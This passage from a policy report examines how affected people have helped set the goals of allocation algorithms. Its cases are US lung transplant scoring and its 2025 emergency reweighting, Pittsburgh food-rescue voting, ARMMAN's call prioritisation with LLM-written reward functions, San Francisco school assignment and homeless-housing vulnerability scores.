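| Patients | 10% | 17% |
| General public and others | 1% | 17% |

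The participant shares add up to 101 because of rounding. The adjustment helps, but professionals still have two-thirds of the influence because they fill four of the six groups. It also gives each of the roughly four members of the public about 65 times as much influence as a hospital professional. With so few members of the public, one person with unusual views could noticeably change the result. If the network wanted patients to have half the influence, it would need to say so openly and recruit many more of them.

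The questions also affected the answers. Participants compared short descriptions of candidates, such as someone who could no longer have dialysis and someone a short drive from the donor hospital. Four days after the exercise opened, the network changed the description of the nearby candidate to clarify that the alternative was a very long flight. Extreme cases make each choice vivid, but putting a dying patient ahead of a nearby one doesn't show how much weight a person thinks distance should have among patients in ordinary health.

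Several participants objected that the right weight for distance depended on the kidney. They wanted to keep lower-quality kidneys close to the donor, because these tolerate long journeys poorly, but thought distance mattered much less for good ones. To reflect this, the network would need different weights for different kidneys or a rating scale that takes quality into account.

Larkin warns that the exercise was not an opinion survey and asks the kidney committee to read the comments alongside the ratings. That is good advice, because opinions varied within every group, so many comparisons ended up near the middle. Participants were split on whether children or past living donors should come first. One donor commented that they had been promised priority and that lowering it would break faith with everyone who had donated, an argument that an average weight would not have shown.

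### The change in November 2025

Organisations that recover organs from donors are supposed to offer them to candidates in list order. Sometimes they skip ahead, often because they fear that a lung or kidney will go to waste while they wait for replies. OPTN calls this allocation out of sequence. It reports that HRSA's preliminary analysis in October 2025 found the practice had increased for lungs after the new score began in 2023.

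About 15 percent of lungs were allocated out of sequence in 2024, so the weights that patients and specialists had debated for years did not decide who got them. A candidate who ranked first could lose the lungs to someone ranked much lower. According to OPTN's (2025) summary, an HRSA representative told the lung committee on 17 November that the practice had affected about 90 percent of people on the waiting list. The representative added that compliance had declined most in the Northeast and Midwest, where the score had changed allocation a lot, and less in the West, where it had changed little.

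The proposed remedy was to give more weight to nearness, on the theory that organ recovery staff will have less reason to skip distant hospitals if fewer of them appear at the top of the list. The committee examined simulations of three new distance scales. With the second scale and 15 percent of the weight on efficiency, lungs travelled about 100 nautical miles less, and the typical number of hospitals among the first 25 places on the list fell from 16 to 14. Waiting-list deaths rose slightly, but within the simulation's margin of error. Short candidates and children got slightly fewer transplants.

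Committee members doubted that this would fix the problem. One calculated that working through the first 20 candidates could take at least 11 hours, because each hospital has an hour to respond at first and then 30 minutes for each of its candidates. That delay would be the same wherever the hospitals were. The board had already approved earlier measures to make offers more efficient, but they had not yet been put into practice. Members also noticed that out-of-sequence offers had recently declined without any change to the score.

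All 12 committee members who voted recommended leaving the weights alone while monitoring the trend. The committee then voted on what to do if the board insisted on a change. Nine members chose the 15 percent option as probably the least harmful, and three abstained.

The board met three days later. According to OPTN's (2025) summary of that meeting, out-of-sequence offers for lungs were already approaching the level seen before the new score. Board members worried that the improvement might last only while people were watching. They voted 30 to 2 to raise the weight on efficiency to 15 percent as an emergency action, which let them skip the usual public comment beforehand. OPTN (2026) says the board acted in response to a directive from HRSA.

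The board took the extra five points proportionally from everything else.

| | Weight from 2023 | Emergency weight |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting-list survival | 25 | 23.61 |
| Survival after transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Biology | 15 | 14.17 |
| Patient access | 25 | 23.61 |
| Placement efficiency | 10 | 15 |

Even small changes like these can decide a close case. Suppose two candidates differ only in efficiency and urgency, and one has an efficiency rating 60 points higher because she lives nearer. Under the 2023 weights, that gave her a 6-point lead in the total score, and the other candidate needed an urgency rating 24 points higher than hers to catch up. Under the emergency weights, her lead is 9 points and the other candidate needs an urgency rating 38 points higher than hers. This example leaves out the new distance scale, which also changes the efficiency ratings.

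Taking points proportionally is a choice about values, even though it seems neutral. It cut the blood type points for type O candidates from 5 to 4.72, about two years after the network had raised them to correct a mistake. Sinha would prefer to restore the old weights. If the board keeps 15 percent, he thinks it should take all five points from the 20 given to children, who he says would still rank ahead of any adult. But priority for children was among the things participants in the 2020 exercise wanted most. The emergency process gave patients no chance to choose between these options before the board voted.

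The final weights are still much closer to the community's answers than to the old policy, since efficiency has 15 percent of the weight, down from 81. The override had a modest effect on the ranking, and the simulations could not show a clear increase in deaths. It was a much bigger change to the process. The original weights took more than two years of consultation, from a concept paper in August 2019 to the board's meeting in December 2021, and the board replaced them within about two months of HRSA raising the problem.

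### Objections after the vote

Patient groups objected to the new weights and to how the board had adopted them. In February 2026, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) sent HRSA and the network a letter supported by 17 other groups. The groups asked why the board had overridden its experts, when the change would take effect, and whether there would be a public comment period. They also argued that out-of-sequence allocation had largely resolved itself, and that moving points away from biological factors would increase deaths among hard-to-match patients.

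The letter is right about the trend but overstates the evidence on deaths. The committee saw only a slight rise, which could have been due to chance. But a specialist from the national transplant registry warned it that counting deaths could miss some of the harm, because people who wait longer may survive but reach surgery much sicker.

Miller and Alcorn list at least eight of the 17 groups among those that heard about the score and could comment on it while the committee was designing it. That earlier consultation may have had a lasting benefit, since these groups knew what the points meant and could object in detail when the board moved them. But they had no power to stop the change, and neither did the transplant recipients on the lung committee, who also opposed it according to the Lung Transplant Foundation's *An Urgent Advocacy Update on Lung Allocation Changes*.

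The emergency weights took effect in May 2026, almost six months after the vote. Critics see that gap as evidence that there was no emergency, since the network could have held a comment period in the meantime. Preparing the software and notifying hospitals takes time, but it is hard to see why the public could not have commented during that time.

HRSA's *May 2026 update* (2026) invited comments on the change until 3 July, but the new weights were in use before the comment period closed. Many comments came from patients and transplant doctors who wanted the old weights back. William Simmons, a Californian with a rare genetic lung disease, wrote that he had almost died waiting for his transplant and that the change would kill patients like him. Two doctors who run the lung programme at Tampa General Hospital argued that hospitals unwilling to fly long distances could already filter out distant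 offers, so there was no need to penalise patients at hospitals that were willing.

The comments are not a fair sample of opinion. The Lung Transplant Foundation's campaign page, *Protect the Future of Lung Transplantation* (2026), supplied a template letter, and some submissions repeat its wording. Organisations that recover organs may also see the problem differently. One, LifeLink of Florida, told OPTN (2026) that out-of-sequence allocation deserved thoughtful attention. In the 2020 exercise, professionals from such organisations gave efficiency more weight than other groups did.

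The comment period also had practical problems. A web page error hid comments submitted after 22 May, according to OPTN's (2026) summary of a board meeting on 5 June. HRSA staff said it was a technical fault and told contractors to correct it. A board member at the meeting asked for public figures on out-of-sequence allocation for each organ, which would help people judge whether the emergency change was working, but HRSA was still preparing them.

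The dispute has also affected other organs. HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) says the agency told the network to stop developing related scores until it had dealt with out-of-sequence allocation. In January 2026, nearly four years after 431 people compared criteria for kidneys, their answers had still not led to a new kidney score.

The emergency lung weights expire around May 2027, 12 months after they took effect, unless the board adopts or replaces them first. The board doesn't seem to have held a final vote yet. HRSA's list of the board's decisions from 6 November 2026 includes nothing on the lung score.

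## How much have affected people decided in allocation algorithms built with them?

Affected people have usually decided very little. In a few projects they have helped choose which factors an allocation algorithm considers and how much weight each gets, but someone else has almost always kept the final say. The most thorough attempt to let them set the goal directly was a research project on distributing surplus food in Pittsburgh. On past data, the participants' system distributed food more evenly than the food organisation's staff had, but the organisation doesn't seem to have ever used it.

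### Surplus food in Pittsburgh

412 Food Rescue is a non-profit that moves unsold food from donors, such as grocery shops, to organisations that feed people. At the time of the project, a staff dispatcher chose a recipient for each donation, and a volunteer signed up through an app to deliver it. On a busy day one dispatcher handled more than 100 donations. In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues report that 20 percent of the recipient organisations were getting 70 percent of the donations. Nobody had planned this, but dispatchers often chose whichever recipient was convenient, and they tended to remember the organisations they had used recently.

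The organisation wanted software that would spread the food more fairly without making volunteers drive much further. These aims can conflict, because donors are often in wealthier areas. Over a year, the researchers asked staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations how to balance the two aims.

The researchers began with a list of factors. They took the considerations that people had mentioned most often in earlier interviews and kept those with reliable data:

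- travel time from the donor
- the number of people the organisation serves
- poverty, income and access to fresh food in its clients' neighbourhood
- the time since its last donation, and its total over three months
- whether the food is a common type, such as bread, or a less common one, such as meat

The researchers chose which of the participants' ideas to put on the list. For example, the list doesn't include how quickly an organisation could hand out food, although this had also come up in the interviews.

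Each participant then answered 40 to 50 questions. Every question described two possible recipients and asked which one should get the donation. From the answers, software estimated how much weight that person put on each factor, which gave a personal formula for scoring any recipient. People don't always answer consistently, so the method treats each choice as partly random. Procaccia (2026), one of the researchers, sets out the assumptions in a lecture called *Social Choice and AI*. They imply that:

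chance of choosing A over B = Φ(A's score − B's score)

Φ is the cumulative normal curve. It gives 50 percent when the scores are equal and about 84 percent when A is one point ahead. The software searches for the weights that make the person's answers most likely.

Participants could also write a rule themselves by assigning points to each factor. Of the fifteen people who did both and compared the results, ten preferred the formula the software had learned. On 50 new pairs, the learned formulas matched people's choices 83 percent of the time on average, compared with 78 percent for the rules they wrote themselves. Some results were poor, though, and one volunteer's learned formula was right only 56 percent of the time, hardly better than tossing a coin.

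The two methods could also produce different goals for the same person. One employee favoured poor neighbourhoods when she wrote her own rule, but when she compared pairs she thought about real deliveries and put more weight on travel time. She kept the second version because she found it more realistic. Both sets of answers were presumably sincere, so a sponsor could influence the goal just by choosing which method to use.

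### One election per donation

For each new donation, every participant's formula ranks all possible recipients, and the rankings count as votes. The system combines them with a Borda count, which gives a recipient more points the higher each formula ranks it. With three recipients, first place is worth two points, second place one and last place none.

The groups' votes had different weights. Nearly all participants thought influence should depend on a person's role, and on average they proposed giving staff 46 percent of the influence, recipient organisations 24 percent, volunteers 19 percent and donors 11 percent. The table uses invented rankings to show how this weighting could work for one donation.

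| Group and its votes | Nearby pantry | Shelter at medium distance | Distant pantry in a poor area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff (46) | 2 points | 1 | 0 |
| Recipient organisations (24) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Volunteers (19) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Donors (11) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total, after multiplying by votes | 111 | **119** | 70 |

Only the volunteers put the shelter first, but it wins because no group put it last. A Borda count often favors compromises like this. But unlike the Method of Equal Shares, it doesn't guarantee a minority anything. If the same groups always preferred distant pantries in poor areas, they could lose on every donation.

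Each group's votes were split equally among its members, so the three employees had about 15 votes each, while the eight people from recipient organisations had 3 each. Participants gave staff this much power because staff understood the whole operation. That is a reasonable argument, but dispatchers' habits had also made the distribution so uneven.

Lee and colleagues seem to go too far in thinking it would be virtually impossible for anyone to gain by answering strategically. They reason that each formula votes on many unpredictable donations, but a pantry in a very poor neighbourhood doesn't need to predict any particular donation to know that a heavy weight on poverty will help it. With 3 votes in 100 it could not gain much, but several similar organisations together might.

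### The vote on past donations

The researchers tested the system on 1,760 donations from five months of 2018, when 380 organisations were eligible to receive food.

| | Dispatchers | Participants' system |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index (0 is equal, 100 means one organisation gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the least-served half | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
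| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

Food went to more organisations and to somewhat poorer areas, and, encouragingly, the typical trip was shorter. But a random draw among the eligible organisations spread the food even more evenly, with a Gini index of 32, so an even distribution doesn't require a year of workshops. The participants' weights were more useful for spreading food evenly while also favouring poorer areas.

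The simulation excluded organisations that were closed or didn't take that type of food, but it left out some of the other constraints dispatchers faced, so a few of its improvements might have been impossible in practice. The researchers also didn't test a formula written by the staff alone. Software that only tracked which organisations had gone longest without food might have achieved much of the same gain.

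### Two steps from the vote

The project began with 23 participants, and 15 completed every session. All but one of the original group were white. Of the 16 who answered a survey, 14 had at least a bachelor's degree, whereas about half of Porto Alegre's participants had not finished primary school.

The people who eat the food did not take part. Staff of the recipient organisations represented them, and a formula then determined each staff member's vote. Families using food pantries had no vote of their own in the final system, although an animal shelter did, because one of the eight recipient representatives worked there.

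Lee and colleagues explain that clients generally don't know where their food comes from, and so lack the experience to judge the effects on everyone involved. They add that 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for clients. The missing contact details are a real problem, although pantry staff could have handed out invitations. The argument about experience is less convincing, because someone can have a view on whether poverty should matter more than distance without knowing how a dispatcher works.

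All the participants said that including several groups made the algorithm and the organisation seem fairer, and eight came away with a more positive view of 412 Food Rescue. However, they had volunteered and were talking to the people who had built the system with them. One donor said he thought the algorithm was fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers, and that trust might not last if the staff changed.

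Showing people each other's weights had mixed effects. An employee learned that volunteers cared less about travel time than she had assumed. But one volunteer trusted the organisation less once she saw that its staff put little weight on poverty, income and access to food. Her reaction seems reasonable, and a sponsor that publishes its priorities can expect some people to dislike them.

### What the organisation uses now

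The researchers planned to test the system in the field next, but there seems to be no published account of anyone using it. Procaccia's spring 2026 lecture still presents only the results on historical data.

*People Over Algorithms* describes software that 412 Food Rescue's platform offers to food charities. The software suggests recipients based on several factors, including the time since their last donation, and a person decides. Ridge, who wrote the piece and works for the platform, reports that deliveries to the quarter of sites receiving the fewest have doubled since the feature appeared. This may be a real improvement, though doubling is easy from a very low starting point. She mentions no vote by donors, volunteers or recipients on how much each factor should count.

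Newer AI research with the organisation has mostly been about volunteers. *RescueLens* (Raman, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that sorts volunteers' comments and identifies the donors and recipients staff should contact. The organisation has used it since May 2025. *Contextual Budget Bandit for Food Rescue Volunteer Engagement* (2025) is about notifying volunteers of deliveries, and neither system decides who gets food.

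A separate platform, running since April 2024, does decide which food bank gets each rejected truckload of food. According to *Automating Food Drop* (2024), the platform's researchers chose the matching algorithm using theory and experiments. Experts can choose an algorithm much faster than 23 people meeting over a year, which may partly explain why their system reached daily use.

### Phone calls to mothers in India

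ARMMAN, a non-profit in India, sends weekly recorded health messages to pregnant women and new mothers. Some women stop listening, and health workers phone to encourage them to continue. A few dozen callers can't reach thousands of women each week, so ARMMAN uses an algorithm to choose whom they call.

The algorithm is based on a restless bandit, a mathematical model for repeatedly choosing which few people to help out of many when everyone's situation keeps changing. The model treats each mother as either listening or not, and estimates how likely she is to be listening next week with a call and without one. The algorithm then ranks mothers by the Whittle index, which measures how much a call would add, including its effect on later weeks.

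A reward function sets the allocation goal by assigning a value to each outcome. Suppose a call would raise Mother A's chance of listening next week from 20 to 60 percent, and Mother B's from 70 to 80 percent. If listening is worth one point for everyone, calling A adds 0.4 points and calling B adds 0.1. If B has a high-risk pregnancy and her listening is worth five points, calling her adds 0.5, and she gets the call instead of A.

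*A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (Behari, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that restless bandit models have reduced drop-offs in engagement by about 30 percent in real use. But the standard reward, one point for any mother who listened, was an incomplete goal. *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health* (Jain, Varakantham and colleagues, 2024) reports that, according to ARMMAN's staff, this reward gave similar priority to mothers at very different risk of complications. Lower-risk mothers often had other resources and people to rely on.

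Health workers can't easily fix this themselves, because it is hard to predict how a change in the reward will affect who gets called. Behari and colleagues propose using a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, to turn a plain request into a reward function:

1. A planner types a request, such as "prioritise low-income mothers".
2. The language model writes several possible reward functions as computer code.
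3. A simulation estimates which groups would benefit under each one, by features such as age, income and education.
4. The language model picks the function that best fits the request and uses it as an example when writing the next set.

In a different approach by Jain and colleagues, health experts say which kinds of mothers should get more calls and which should get fewer, and software calculates the rewards that would produce this change.

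Turning a plain-language request into a reward function can involve a choice about values. Suppose a planner asks for priority for "low-income mothers and older mothers". One reward function might give a point only to mothers who are both. Another might give a point for each description that fits, so a mother who is both gets two. Both are fair readings, but a young mother on a low income gets nothing from the first and one point from the second.

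### A separate judge for competing requests

When a request names two groups, the language model also has to choose how to balance them. *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) found that it did this unpredictably. Sometimes it strongly favoured one group, and sometimes it picked a reward function when another was better for both.

Their alternative, the Social Choice Language Model, takes this choice away from the language model. The language model still writes the candidates (20 in the experiments). A separate part called the adjudicator then scores each candidate on how well it meets each part of the request, and combines the scores using a social welfare function that the user has chosen. Of the three main options, the utilitarian rule adds the scores, the Nash rule multiplies them, and the egalitarian rule uses only the lowest. Here is an invented example with three candidates.

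| Candidate | Low-income mothers | Older mothers | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 2 | **12** | 20 | 2 |
| Y | 7 | 4 | 11 | **28** | 4 |
| Z | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 | **5** |

Each rule produces a different winner. A planner who wants the largest total benefit would choose X, and one who wants neither group to fall behind would choose Z. The choice is still difficult, but people can see and argue about it.

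The scores are estimates, so Verma and colleagues also prove a limit on how much estimation errors can worsen the choice. If every estimate is between α times the true score and the true score divided by α, the chosen candidate's combined score falls below the best available by at most a fraction 1 − α². If α is 0.9, the loss is at most 19 percent.

The system was tested in simulations of 2,100 mothers, with 210 calls a week for 12 weeks. The mothers' features and their behaviour without calls came from ARMMAN's records, but the effect of a call was mostly invented because the records contained few calls. The adjudicator's choices helped the groups named in the request more than the language model's own choices did, both in total and for the group that gained less.

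It was also better at avoiding side effects. For example, giving priority to low-income mothers can take calls away from mothers with more education, even if nobody asked for that. The researchers added an instruction to keep the distribution across other features unchanged.

| | Combined gain for the groups named | Unintended shift elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 6.8% | 0.30 |
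| Language model alone, with the added instruction | −0.3% | 0.28 |
| With adjudicator | 13.1% | 0.32 |
| With adjudicator and the added instruction | 15.4% | 0.10 |

With the extra instruction, the language model alone lost all the benefit to the priority groups and barely reduced the side effects. Both studies used Gemini Pro, a 2023 model, and current models would probably do better. The adjudicator would still be useful because a planner can check which rule it applied.

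Behari and colleagues and Verma and colleagues tested their systems only in simulation. In both, health workers or planners write the requests, and the user who chooses the social welfare function is presumably one of them. Mothers neither write requests nor choose the function. Verma and colleagues describe their method in terms of voting, but the voters are the parts of a request, not people.

They say it could easily handle requests from several users, so mothers could in principle submit their own. The sponsor would then have to decide how to count those requests. Under the utilitarian rule, for example, a group that submitted the same request twice would have twice the influence.

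### Eighty projects that called themselves participatory

The food project gave its participants unusually broad influence. For *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Delgado, Madaio and colleagues reviewed 80 research papers on AI systems designed with participatory methods and interviewed 12 of the researchers involved.

| What participants could do | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Help shape the user interface | 80 |
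| Help shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Give input on the type of model, its features, its objective or its decision thresholds | 8 |
| Take part throughout the project | 3 |
| Rule out using AI | 0 |

Most projects asked people for their preferences and then left the design to the researchers. In 74 of the 80 projects, the leaders chose who took part. The interviewed researchers often wanted to give participants more power but lacked the time or money, or had managers who had already settled the main questions. One who had worked on resource allocation regretted including only people who were easy to contact and leaving out those the project was supposed to help.

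The review covers academic papers on many kinds of AI, so it may not represent what governments and charities do. In a more recent paper, *A Participatory Learning Framework for Multi-Stakeholder Decision-Making*, Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei (2025) say that participatory methods still mostly suit the settings they were developed in. That would make it expensive for a housing agency to adopt one developed elsewhere.

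The same researcher who regretted leaving people out told Delgado and colleagues that participants' values changed during the project. Someone might begin by wanting resources to go to places nearby but, after comparing many pairs, start to think about poverty and income, partly because other people might care about them. This is only one researcher's account, but something similar happened in Pittsburgh. A volunteer there had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, but decided when writing a rule that size shouldn't matter.

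Such changes may be a good sign, since people are supposed to learn from deliberation, but changing answers make it harder to say which ones a system should follow. A formula fitted to someone's answers on the first day could misrepresent them by the last day, and its votes will still reflect those first-day answers years later unless somebody updates it.

### The schools that weren't on the list

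From 2011, San Francisco's school district gave families a direct role in its assignment algorithm by having them rank the schools they wanted each year. The algorithm was designed to satisfy as many of those preferences as the number of places allowed. Some children had priority, such as those with a sibling at the school or from areas with low-performing schools, and a lottery broke ties. The district hoped for fairer access and more diverse classrooms. By 2018 diversity had fallen, many schools were more segregated than their neighbourhoods, and the school board voted to redesign the system.

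*What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (Robertson and Salehi, 2020) argues that ranking a fixed list of options is a poor way to give people a voice. The district's African American Parent Advisory Council wanted good programmes in neighbourhoods with few resources, so that children wouldn't have to leave their communities to get a decent education. Parents couldn't express that by ranking the existing schools. A family without a car might rank a school highly because it was the only one they could reach, and the algorithm would treat this as a preference like any other.

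Giving every child their first choice wouldn't have achieved the district's aims either. The schools would still have been heavily segregated, because families' choices were segregated. Most children with priority for living near low-performing schools got their first choice, but many still enrolled in under-served schools.

*Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* (Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi, 2021) adds evidence from interviews with 13 parents, online discussions and 4,594 kindergarten applications. Parents found it stressful to research 72 elementary schools. Many tried to game an algorithm that economists had designed to make honest rankings the best strategy. The interviews provide less evidence about the families the system served worst, since nine of the 12 parents who gave their background came from households with a graduate degree and only one described their income as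 low.

Robertson and Salehi would keep some role for preferences. They suggest that families could say what matters to them in a school, such as distance or a language programme, and help set the order of the priority groups. They also want to give families the kind of simulation that led officials in 2014 to reject a change that would have made access less fair. These suggestions would give families more say in the allocation goal, but they wouldn't provide a better school nearby. Homeless people choosing weights for allocating 100 flats would have the same problem if they most wanted more flats.

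### Was the result binding?

City budgeting and these algorithms differ most clearly in what happens after people have given their answers.

| Case | What affected people decided | Was it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Porto Alegre | Criteria, weights and public works | In practice, but not in law |
| Most city project votes | Which projects to fund | Usually, within a small budget |
| US lung score | Comparisons that helped set the weights | No, and the board later changed the weights |
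| 412 Food Rescue | Personal weights and each group's share of the vote | No, the dispatcher could choose someone else |
| ARMMAN | Nothing directly | Not applicable |
| San Francisco schools | Their own ranking of existing schools | Yes for the ranking, but the district set the goal |

The test needs care because people can have guaranteed influence over an algorithm without choosing its goal. San Francisco's algorithm had to use families' rankings, which gave them more guaranteed influence than the lung patients or the Pittsburgh volunteers had, but the district had chosen the goal. In Porto Alegre, residents could change the formula itself.

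The Pittsburgh participants didn't want their votes to be fully binding, and almost all of them were glad that a dispatcher would make the final choice from 12 recommendations. Some discretion makes sense because a dispatcher might know something that isn't in the data, such as that someone at one organisation likes to make peach pies. But a dispatcher who always picked the most convenient of the 12 could bring back some of the old pattern while appearing to follow the vote.

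Porto Alegre's residents had no legal guarantee either, but thousands of them knew what the city had promised. An organisation that quietly drops a set of weights faces much less pressure. For example, food pantry clients who never knew about the Pittsburgh vote could hardly complain that nobody had applied its results.

In *The Right to AI*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) propose giving communities power over the objectives of AI systems that affect them and over the risks those systems may take. They suggest local AI councils, public audits and shared control of data. They warn that participation becomes tokenistic when people have no real decision-making power, a description that fits most of the projects Delgado and colleagues reviewed.

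They argue for such a right but do not test it. They also accept that technical oversight and legal accountability may limit participation in high-stakes areas such as health care. That is a large exception for allocation systems, because it covers organs and much of the other care that people compete for. A local council might then have full control over how a charity distributes bread but only an advisory role in allocating lungs.

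## Where would a budgeting process for AI allocation goals fail, and what could be done?

A vote on an AI system's weights could go wrong at almost any stage, but the worst failures would probably come from outside the vote: who can get on the list, what is missing from the agency's records, and whether anyone has to act on the result. Supportive housing for homeless people is a good case for studying these failures because US agencies already use scores to ration it, and researchers have asked homeless people what they think of the scores.

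### How agencies score homeless people

Permanent supportive housing is a home with no time limit, plus services such as mental health care. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues, 2025) reports that Los Angeles had about 75,000 homeless people in 2024 but only about 22,000 permanent units, most of them already occupied. Federal rules require local agencies that receive homelessness funding to assess people in a standard way and give priority to the most vulnerable.

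Most agencies adopted the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire about housing history, health, risks and daily life. In Los Angeles it had 35 questions and gave a score from 0 to 17. A score of 8 or more used to put someone in line for permanent supportive housing, with the highest scores first. The Markup's *How We Investigated L.A.'s Homelessness Scoring System* (2023) notes that HUD, the federal housing department, listed the tool in a 2015 report as one way to meet HUD's requirement, but acknowledged that the evidence for such tools was limited. KFF Health News cites an estimate that two-thirds of homeless agencies still use it.

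The Markup, a non-profit newsroom, analysed more than 130,000 Los Angeles surveys. White people scored in the neediest range more often than Black people, and the gap persisted from year to year. The Los Angeles Times (2023) describes a woman named Jones who scored too low for housing and kept asking her case manager why, but he didn't know.

A gap in scores doesn't prove bias by itself, because one group could be worse off. *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (2023), a three-year project in Los Angeles, provides better evidence because it compared scores with what happened to people later. The questionnaire was not much better than a random guess at predicting who would go to jail, enter hospital, be held for psychiatric care or die. Black and Latino people generally scored lower than white people even when they were more likely to experience these outcomes.

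Los Angeles and Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, have replaced the tool in different ways.

| Score | Source of the facts | What it tries to measure |
|---|---|---|
| VI-SPDAT | 35 questions | General vulnerability |
| Los Angeles replacement | 19 reworded questions | Risk of jail, hospital, psychiatric holds or death |
| Allegheny Housing Assessment | County records | Risk of jail, a hospital stay for mental health or addiction, or at least four emergency room visits within a year |

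The CESTTRR team reports that its 19 questions raised a measure of accuracy by 11 percent and cut a measure of bias from 5.9 to 0.7 percent for Black people and from 3.2 to 0.2 percent for Latino people. A notice for *Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT) Training* in April 2026 describes the 19-question tool as the replacement assessment for adults.

### What homeless people and frontline workers want

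For *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI* (2023), Kuo, Jones and colleagues interviewed 21 people in a county whose score predicts much the same events as Allegheny's. Twelve were or had been homeless, and the others worked for the county or for charities.

Some rejected ranking people because they saw housing as a right. Others accepted that a shortage makes some ranking necessary, but objected that the score predicts jail stays and emergency visits, which cost the county money. They suspected that the score favoured people who cause trouble for others over people who suffer quietly. A county worker pointed out that someone who goes to the emergency room every week and then disappears into a tent is probably getting sicker, although in the records they appear to be getting better.

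This suggests that participation doesn't always produce one right goal. In Los Angeles, a community advisory board of about 20 people, most of whom had been homeless, helped choose an outcome that also included jail and hospital stays. The two groups may have had different values, but they also faced different questions. The Los Angeles board needed an outcome that could be measured with existing county data, while Kuo's participants could object to the data itself.

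Frontline workers wanted more room for judgement. One had to work hard to get help for a man who scored 3 out of 10, even though he had schizophrenia and had lived in abandoned houses for two years. Staff could ask for an exception but felt discouraged from doing so. Participants also wanted the county to use its data for other purposes, such as finding services for people and sparing them from repeating a painful story at every office.

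In *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) held workshops with 35 people, mostly affected parents and caseworkers. Most opposed the models that predict which children are at risk, and many of their suggestions needed little or no technology. People have more reason to fear a child protection score, which can lead to an investigation, than a housing score, which might get them a flat. But a housing agency should still expect some people to oppose its scoring model.

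Bondre argues that participatory projects struggle to conclude "don't build this", because their funding and the careers of the people running them depend on building something. The simplest remedy is to put a lottery on the ballot as an alternative to the score. If the agency dropped the score, it would still have 100 homes for 1,000 households and would need another rule. OrgCode, one of the organisations behind the VI-SPDAT, meant it to replace luck, first-come-first-served allocation, and housing as a reward for good behaviour. A lottery would at least give every household the same 10 percent chance, without anyone claiming to know who deserves a home most.

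### Weights are harder to judge than a playground

Residents can picture who would use a playground, but most people can't tell from a weight of 0.6 on need who would get a home. Professionals find these choices hard too. Johnston and colleagues showed 13 Los Angeles policymakers two versions of an AI matching policy. One gave each racial group the same chance of supportive housing, and the other gave each the same chance of leaving homelessness. In tests on past data, about 300 more people successfully left homelessness under either version, but the policymakers could not agree on which kind of equality the system should aim for.

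An invented example shows why the two conflict. Suppose there are 30 homes for two groups of 100 people, and nobody leaves homelessness without one. In the first group, 80 percent of people who get a home keep it, and in the second, 40 percent do.

| Rule | Homes for each group | People still housed in each group | Total still housed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chance of a home | 15 and 15 | 12 and 6 | 18 |
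| Equal chance of staying housed | 10 and 20 | 8 and 8 | 16 |

For example, a Los Angeles committee found that Black people received supportive housing at equal or higher rates than other groups but returned to homelessness much more often. Someone could reasonably respond either by giving them more homes or by finding out what was going wrong in the homes they already had.

The best remedy is to show people results instead of weights. The agency can run each option on last year's applicants and show which kinds of households would get homes, along with a few realistic invented cases. Kuo and colleagues similarly used eight short comic strips, each explaining one part of the system, such as its data or what it predicts. The strips suited people who read poorly, and a fictional applicant let participants talk about the system without discussing their own lives. Participants gave detailed criticisms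 of the data and the predicted outcomes, although county staff had doubted that people without AI expertise could say anything useful about the system.

That is good evidence that people can understand such a system with about two hours of individual help, but nobody asked them to pick weights matching their own values, so it doesn't show that they would. Simulated results also depend on the model being right. The lung simulations missed the harm to patients with blood type O, so a panel would need to see a range of possible results rather than a single number.

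### The people who never come to the meeting

Homeless people move around, lose phones and may have good reasons to avoid officials. In Allegheny, people lose their place on the waiting list if staff can't reach them for 45 days, unless they are in a shelter or an outreach programme. An agency that invites people from its list will therefore miss some of those who most need a say. One medical worker told Kuo and colleagues that the county should worry about "who's not in the waiting room".

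Organisers tend to fill the gap with people who are easier to find. *RelAItionship Building* (2025), a review of how AI projects recruit participants, finds that they often recruit the people who use a system's decisions or create its data. In housing, those would mostly be staff. The Los Angeles board did better, since 73 percent of its members had experienced homelessness. But 59 percent were service providers, so at least 32 percent were both. Someone who was once homeless and now works for a charity can be an excellent representative, but she may see the system differently from someone who is homeless now.

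A paid panel drawn by lot should help, because it doesn't rely on people having the time and confidence to volunteer. Winterthur's panel is encouraging, but its members had addresses, so to include homeless people the agency would need to combine its own list with names from street outreach teams, food services and clinics. It would also need to offer sessions by phone or near where people sleep. Kuo and colleagues recruited through workers whom homeless people already trusted, and paid $60 for a session of just under two hours. This is sensible, but it gives the workers some control over who takes part.

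A simple draw can also miss small groups. If 5 percent of the people in the draw live in cars, a random panel of 30 has about a one in five chance of including none of them. The agency should reserve some seats for such groups and fill them by drawing lots within each group.

It is harder to decide how far to include the general public. A citizens' assembly would normally draw its members from the whole city. Young (2025), in *Participatory AI?*, warns that this may dilute the concerns of the people most affected with the opinions of people who have little at stake. In a city of 300,000, a random panel of 40 would probably include nobody from the 1,000 households on the list. Most members should be drawn by lot from affected people, even if that makes the panel less representative of the taxpayers who fund the homes.

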